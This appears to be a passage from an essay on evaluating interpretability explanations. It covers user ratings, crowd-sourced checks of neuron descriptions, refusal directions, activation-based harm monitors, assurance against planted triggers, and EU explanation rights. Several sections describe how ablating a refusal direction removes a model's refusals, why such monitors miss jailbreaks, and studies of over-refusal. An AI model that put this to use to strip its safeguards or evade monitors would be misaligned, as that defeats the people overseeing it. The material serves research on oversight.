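Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For the income model, LIME averaged 5.4 and a combination of all the methods averaged 5.1, although LIME had improved prediction accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and the combination by only 0.3. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 for an individual explanation was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, so the ratings may have carried no information about whether students would predict correctly.

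The decision studies found similar gaps between what people reported and what they did. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, 53% of participants found explanations useful when a person had chosen the highlighted phrases, compared with 38% when the AI had chosen them, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. But they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely.

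A person rating an explanation can't tell by looking at it whether it is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, and she doesn't know how well she would have done without it. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation also vary with the task and the rater's cultural background, which have nothing to do with the model. Ratings do measure whether people like an explanation, which a company may want to know.

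### When the users are experts

Most of these participants were crowd workers or students, and professionals might make better use of an explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) includes some evidence from specialists. It reanalyses 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people under 16 explanation conditions from earlier studies. Among expert dermatologists, advice with an explanation was no better than advice without one. Combining independent judgements from the doctor and the AI raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. Across all the data, this approach beat explained advice in 11 of the 16 conditions. It did worse only at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than guessing.

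Unlike dermatologists, data scientists know about explanation methods, but they have to choose between explanations that conflict, which lay participants never had to do. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. This person said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second, so trust in the model depended on which explanation method someone had run.

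Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a network that predicted whether defendants had a high or low score on COMPAS, a rating of their risk of reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it and gradient-times-input in 7% of the pairs that included that method. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. In 23% of cases they said that LIME and SHAP suited data in tables. None of these reasons involves a test on the network, and participants who chose by intuition were judging how plausible the explanations were.

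The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either use arbitrary rules to resolve disagreements between explanations or don't know how to resolve them. It comes from only 14 people, who had met such disagreements at work and described what they did. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The sample is too small for the percentage to mean much, but the habit probably isn't rare, since people admitted to it so openly.

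*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This would spare data scientists from choosing between conflicting explanations. But methods can agree and still be wrong, and they should sometimes disagree if they measure different things.

### Paying people to check neuron descriptions

People can also help to test an explanation without judging it. Researchers who label neurons have often shown crowd workers the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asked whether the description fits. This has the same weakness as labelling the "lying" unit from its top 50 passages. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead showed workers a description and 15 images and asked them to select the images that contained what it described. The researchers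 then correlated these answers with the neuron's activity across the whole range of images.

Having three people label every image in the collection would cost about $600 for a single description. A small random sample doesn't solve the problem, because most concepts are rare and the sample might not contain the concept at all. The team therefore used importance sampling, which picks the informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The estimated correlation is

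$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i .$$

Here $S$ is the sample of $n$ images, $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activity on image $i$, and $\bar c_i$ records whether the image contains the concept, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of picking image $i$ is $p_i$ under even sampling and $q_i$ under the new scheme. An image that the new scheme is ten times as likely to pick as even sampling therefore counts a tenth as much. To choose $q_i$, the team used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate roughly which images contained the concept. This cut the number of labels needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 30.

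Workers' mistakes were the other difficulty. They gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, one worker will typically mark 9 of those and 129 others. Even if two workers both mark an image, the chance that it contains a lizard is only

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 31\%.$$

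A majority vote would treat this image as definitely a lizard. The team instead used the probability that it was one, starting from SigLIP's guess about each image rather than a flat 1%. This let them use about a fifth as many ratings. Together the two changes reduced the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720, or 72 cents for each of 1,000 descriptions.

The descriptions came from five methods and covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods that use large language models to write descriptions scored only about 0.12, and Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because they use only the strongest activations and describe them too specifically. Even a correlation of 0.19 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity. The comparison limited each description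 to a single concept, and labelling errors probably lowered the scores too, but most of the descriptions still leave out most of what the neuron responds to.

The ranking is less certain than the low scores. The winning method, Linear Explanations, uses SigLIP to write its descriptions, and SigLIP also supplied the starting guesses for interpreting the workers' answers. When the team used the same starting guess for every image, Linear Explanations still came first on both classifiers, but its lead over the runner-up shrank to 0.02 on one and 0.03 on the other, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02 on each score.

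This test covers only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. It also depends on workers recognising the concept, so it may favour simple descriptions over correct ones that take training to apply. For specialised subjects, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest hiring experts, who would cost far more than the 0.4 cents per label paid to crowd workers.

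## Which evidence each purpose requires

How much evidence an explanation needs depends on what someone will use it for. A description that accounts for 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity is a poor guide to what the network computes, but it could still help a developer decide where to look first.

### Levels of evaluation and kinds of user

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that an evaluation should match the claim it is meant to support. They described three levels:

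- application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on the real task, with the people who do that task, such as doctors making diagnoses. An important comparison is with an explanation written by another person;
- human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one, usually with laypeople, who might predict a model's output or say what would change it;
- functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a score that stands in for quality, such as how few features a model uses.

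Evaluation without people is the cheapest kind, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the score. Researchers often skip that step. Colin and colleagues found that the deletion score for heat maps didn't predict how much the maps helped people.

This ordering makes sense if the explanation is for a doctor, because her performance is what matters, but it fits claims about the network itself less well. If a company says that its model contains no trojan, experiments on the network can test the claim without involving any users, while a study of doctors can't, however realistic it is.

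Orgad and colleagues list the audiences for interpretability and what each needs. Developers need to know which training examples to change, and engineers who deploy a model need explanations of its errors. Clinicians and other specialists need explanations in the terms of their field, end users need a short rationale in ordinary language, and auditors need summaries of the whole system. The table is organized by use instead of audience because the same person can need different standards of evidence for different tasks. A developer needs far stronger evidence to certify that a model is safe to release than to look for the cause of a bug.

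| Use | Claim | Decisive test | Error that matters most | Tolerable shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | The network produces the behaviour in this way | Predict new interventions better than rival accounts do | Accepting a wrong mechanism | No practical benefit yet |
| Debugging | This caused the failure | Remove the suspected cause and see whether the failure stops | Repairing the wrong thing | Several false leads first |
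| Monitoring | This signal accompanies the harm | Detect harm on new kinds of input, at a fixed false-alarm rate, better than simpler monitors | Missing real harm | The signal plays no part in causing the harm |
| Steering | Changing this changes the behaviour as intended | Beat prompting and fine-tuning, counting side effects | Unnoticed side effects | Other directions work equally well |
| Assurance | The model lacks this property | A proof, or a search with a known and low miss rate | A false all-clear | False alarms |
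| Reasons for an affected person | These facts about you led to this decision | Change the facts and run the system again | Giving a false reason | No account of the network's internal steps |

### One direction as an example

The refusal direction shows how far apart these standards are. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses. To find it, a researcher averages the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, subtracts, and rescales the result to length 1:

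$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

She can then monitor new requests with $r \cdot h$, which measures how active the direction is. Adding $\alpha r$ to $h$ steers the model towards refusing. Subtracting $(r \cdot h)\,r$ from $h$ ablates the direction, which tests whether refusals depend on it. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests and that ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful ones.

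### Understanding and debugging

For a scientist, those two experiments support the claim that refusal depends on *a* direction. Calling it "the refusal direction" implies that there is only one, and later results contradict this. *Minionese* describes two of these results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

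In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions from prompts that gave a model different reasons not to comply. Some prompts asked for help with a crime, some left out necessary information, and some assumed that the model had a body. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, as if there were only one mechanism.

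Ablation gave different results. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, removing a direction learned from one kind of refusal stopped at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed test set, while removing one learned from all 11 kinds stopped 81%. The gap was narrower in the two other models, and in one of them a single-kind direction stopped 74%, compared with 87% for the mixed one. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a core but also have parts of their own. For a scientist, ablation was more informative than steering because its results should differ depending on whether refusal has one mechanism or several overlapping ones. A scientist who had only steered the model could have wrongly concluded that there was one.

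A developer who is debugging a model has a narrower question, such as why it refuses a harmless request to explain how to kill a Python process. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) suggests that the refusal direction might not reveal this kind of error. Along a direction taken from layer 11 of a model, harmful requests that the model refused were cleanly separated from harmless requests that it answered, but harmless requests that it wrongly refused overlapped with the ones it answered.

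The layer and position matter here. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, took their measurements just before the reply begins and averaged them over all layers. A harmless request that a model had refused scored higher than a harmless request it had answered about 89% of the time. But a high score at that point only shows that the model is about to refuse, which the developer already knows, and she needs to know what triggered the refusal. She could replace "kill" with "stop" in the request and, if the model then answers, look for training examples that taught it to react to "kill". A tool that suggests five wrong causes before the right one is still useful to her, because she can test each in minutes.

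### Monitoring

A monitor's signal only has to rise when harm is present, so it can work well without being part of the mechanism that causes the harm, just as smoke detectors are useful even though smoke doesn't cause fires. Joshi and colleagues suggest a mathematical version of this point. Suppose a classifier separates two classes with a linear rule $w \cdot h$. If an invertible matrix $A$ mixes the features into $h' = Ah$, the weights $w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w$ give exactly the same decisions, so the individual coordinates don't have to mean anything. Steering requires more, because the researcher has to find the right group of directions, and editing one particular fact may require finding the individual direction.

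Mishra and colleagues tested how well activations reveal harmful requests. They used 15 openly available chat models and 38 monitors, each a method for computing a harm score from a model's activations. The test prompts were harmful requests reworded to seem harmless, for example by adding a persuasive justification, and harmless requests reworded to seem harmful, for example by including a violent-sounding word. They reworded some of the prompts themselves and took others from earlier research.

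Any monitor can catch more harm by flagging more prompts, so the monitors were compared at equal false-alarm rates. The baseline was each model's own refusals. The median refusal rate across models was about 4.5% for harmless prompts and 32% for harmful ones. A monitor that reads activations just before the reply, set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, caught a median of 44% of the harmful ones. The typical gain within a single model was smaller than the gap between these medians, at about 7 percentage points. Monitors that used refusal directions caught 40–45%, so by this test they are about as good as any other monitor that reads activations.

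The difficulty is that these monitors mostly detect the model's own decision. Mishra and colleagues showed this with requests on which two models, $A$ and $B$, disagree, one refusing and the other answering. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that $A$'s monitor gives a higher score to a request that $A$ refused than to one that $A$ answered, and define $\pi_{BA}$ in the same way for $B$. Their statistic is

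$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1 .$$

If both monitors measured only how harmful a request is, they would rank the requests identically. Because $A$ refused exactly the requests that $B$ answered, a ranking that is right for $A$ 70% of the time would be right for $B$ 30% of the time, and $\Pi$ would be 0. $\Pi$ is positive when each monitor tracks its own model's behavior. Refusal directions scored 0.44–0.48, about the same as the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal. Monitors that read activations at the end of the user's request, before the model's reply is determined, scored 0.05–0.15. Overall, none of the monitors clearly detected harm better than the refusals did.

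(Mishra and colleagues call a monitor "faithful" if it tracks the harmfulness of the request rather than the model's decision. That is a narrower idea than agreement with the network's computation. A refusal direction could describe the network's decision very accurately and be unfaithful in their sense.)

A safety team could still use a refusal direction to pick out requests that a model nearly refused. It would be a poor backup for the model's own refusals, because a jailbreak that removes the model's tendency to refuse also lowers the score. The monitor therefore fails on the requests for which the team most needs it. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier that takes only the text as input, caught 39.5% of the harmful prompts and doesn't depend on whether the monitored model refuses. For catching jailbreaks, that independence seems worth a detection rate a few points lower.

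Part of the 44% also comes from counting refusals by searching each reply for standard refusal phrases. An outside audit of 135 harmful prompts that a model had supposedly answered found real harmful help in only 13 of the replies. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unusual words. The monitor's recorded catches therefore include many prompts that the model had handled safely.

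If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 44% of harmful requests but also flags 4.5% of harmless ones, only about 1% of its alarms will be for harmful requests. The test prompts were deliberately confusing, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but a team would have to measure it before deciding how many people it needs to review alarms.

### Steering

Refusal directions are very effective at making a model refuse. Joad and colleagues tested them on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal, chosen so that the unsteered model was right on exactly half of each type. At the steering strengths they report for Gemma, all 11 directions raised the refusal rate from 50% to between 92% and 100% on the prompts that called for a refusal.

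They also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to between 93% and 100%. Overall accuracy stayed at about half because the steered model refused nearly everything. A developer who measured only the harmful prompts would conclude that the steering worked very well. These settings were strong, and weaker steering does less damage, but refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as the strength increased. Joad and colleagues say such interventions are unsuitable as principled safety mechanisms.

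For this reason, Orgad and colleagues ask that an intervention beat simple alternatives, such as a well-written prompt, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. A developer who steers a model doesn't need to have found the only direction that works, or the one the network normally uses. If 11 directions increase refusals about equally, she can use any of them. The choice mainly affects the style of the refusal. Some directions produced moral objections, while others produced a curt statement that the request made no sense.

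### Claims of absence

Assurance is the most demanding use because it requires a claim that something is absent. One example is enough to show that a model can give dangerous help, but showing that it can't means ruling out every input and every form the ability might take inside the network.

Testing the model's behaviour can support only part of such a claim. Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answer. The highest rate $p$ of harmful answers that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

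$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.0003$. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could therefore still give up to 30,000 harmful answers daily. Even this limit applies only to requests like those in the test. If someone has planted a trigger of ten particular tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences to try. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave this as a main reason for wanting explanations at all: nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail.

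Looking inside the network could in principle help, since a mechanism that responds to a trigger has to exist in the weights whether or not anyone knows the trigger. Orgad and colleagues argue that without interpretability, developers can't fully establish that a model's aims are acceptable. But they write that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

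A search finds only what its tools can detect. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference, so weighing them can't show that neither is magnetised. Similarly, if an SAE has no entry for deception, deception may still be represented in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or be split among entries whose labels don't suggest it.

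Finding a refusal direction doesn't support this kind of assurance, because it shows only that a model can refuse, not that it always will. Mishra and colleagues computed such directions for all 15 of their models, and some of those models still gave harmful help. For a model with public weights, the direction is even evidence against safety, because anyone who downloads the model can ablate it, and the safeguard is easier to remove the more completely one direction controls refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, steering against the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

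A developer who tries to delete a dangerous ability from a model may be wrong to claim that it is gone. When Joad and colleagues removed one refusal direction from Gemma, most of its refusals remained. Dangerous knowledge may well be spread across more than one direction too.

Narrower assurances are possible, such as a proof of a small model's accuracy, which covers every input. For a large model, an auditor could report that her search found nothing, and that the same search had found 90% of the flaws other people planted in similar models. Readers would then know the search's miss rate, but only for flaws like the planted ones. False alarms take time to investigate, but they are tolerable if the team can do so, whereas a false all-clear can put a dangerous model into use.

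### Reasons for the person affected

Someone whose application for a loan or a benefit is rejected wants to know which facts about her counted, whether they were correct, and what she could change or dispute. In the European Union, she may have a legal right to be told. A diagram of the model's circuits is of little use to her.

The older right comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit inadequate.

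The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, which the customer could understand, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

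Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and she must consider those effects harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, the right applies even when a human makes the final decision. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, and the company that built it must supply the necessary information in its instructions for use. Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt.

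It is now less clear when people can start relying on Article 86. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements as reasons for changing the Act. Under the amended timetable, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems apply to these uses only from 2 December 2027.

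Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply already. But the postponed sections contain the rules for which systems count as high-risk, and the builder's duty to give information to the organisation using the system. A person who demands an explanation before December 2027 may therefore be told that no system is yet legally high-risk, or that the organisation doesn't have the information. The amended timetable has no rule for reconciling these dates, but the GDPR right doesn't depend on them.

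The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. A justification that a language model writes after the decision doesn't meet this requirement unless someone has checked that the reasons it gives affected the result. The Court's suggestion about different data is easier to satisfy, because a company can change a fact and run the system again without looking inside it. Current methods can do this well for a credit score computed from a fixed list of inputs. Feature attribution scores are riskier, because they can be correct by their own definition and still mislead an applicant about whether earning more would help.

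Reasons for a decision are harder to find when the system reads free text. Suppose a benefits office has a chat model assess applications, and the model refuses to process one, so a caseworker rejects it. The office could truthfully report that activity along the refusal direction was high, but this only restates that the model refused. To give a reason, the office would need to find what in the application triggered the refusal. It could delete the applicant's mention of an old arrest and see whether the model now processes the application. But a long application contains hundreds of things to vary, and the model's answer may change from one run to the next. If two sentences would each have triggered the refusal, deleting only one of them changes nothing. No current method reliably finds the reasons in such cases.

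Article 86 also requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, which depends partly on whether the caseworker read the application or simply accepted the output. The office's records can show what the caseworker did, which no analysis of the network can reveal.

### Choosing a flattering standard

If the standard of evidence depends on the purpose, a company could name whichever purpose its explanation already serves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't prevent this. Researchers can choose queries, candidate explanations and a measure of error that favour the explanation they prefer.

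The paper replies that once researchers have made these choices, finding the best explanation becomes an "objective inference problem". For example, a company may choose to evaluate its refusal direction for steering instead of for assurance, but that choice doesn't affect whether the direction also makes the model refuse harmless requests. The paper also requires researchers to report their choices, so that readers can recognise a convenient assumption.

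This reply is correct, but naming a general purpose such as "monitoring" doesn't fully determine which evidence is required. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, whether monitors beat the models' own refusals depended on which harmless requests they used to set the false-alarm rate. When these requests contained alarming words, monitors trained on 2,000 examples of each class caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. The same monitors did worse than the refusals when these requests were written like jailbreaks. At the threshold set using requests with alarming words, one monitor flagged 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, compared with 4% for the model's own refusals.

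Both comparisons are objective, and a company that sells monitors could publish only the first without saying anything false. Reporting how the prompts were chosen helps a careful reader, but she also needs to know which comparison applies to her. That depends on the requests her own system receives, which she can sample.

The best protection is for the person who will rely on an explanation to set the standard it must meet before anyone sees the results. The law already works this way for the refused customer, because the company can't replace the legal standard with its own test of whether customers find its explanations satisfying. Similarly, a hospital buying a diagnostic model could specify which errors its doctors need to catch, and a regulator could specify the miss rate it will accept from an audit. Developers can still report steering results as such, but a regulator who has asked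 for a miss rate will notice that those results don't include one.
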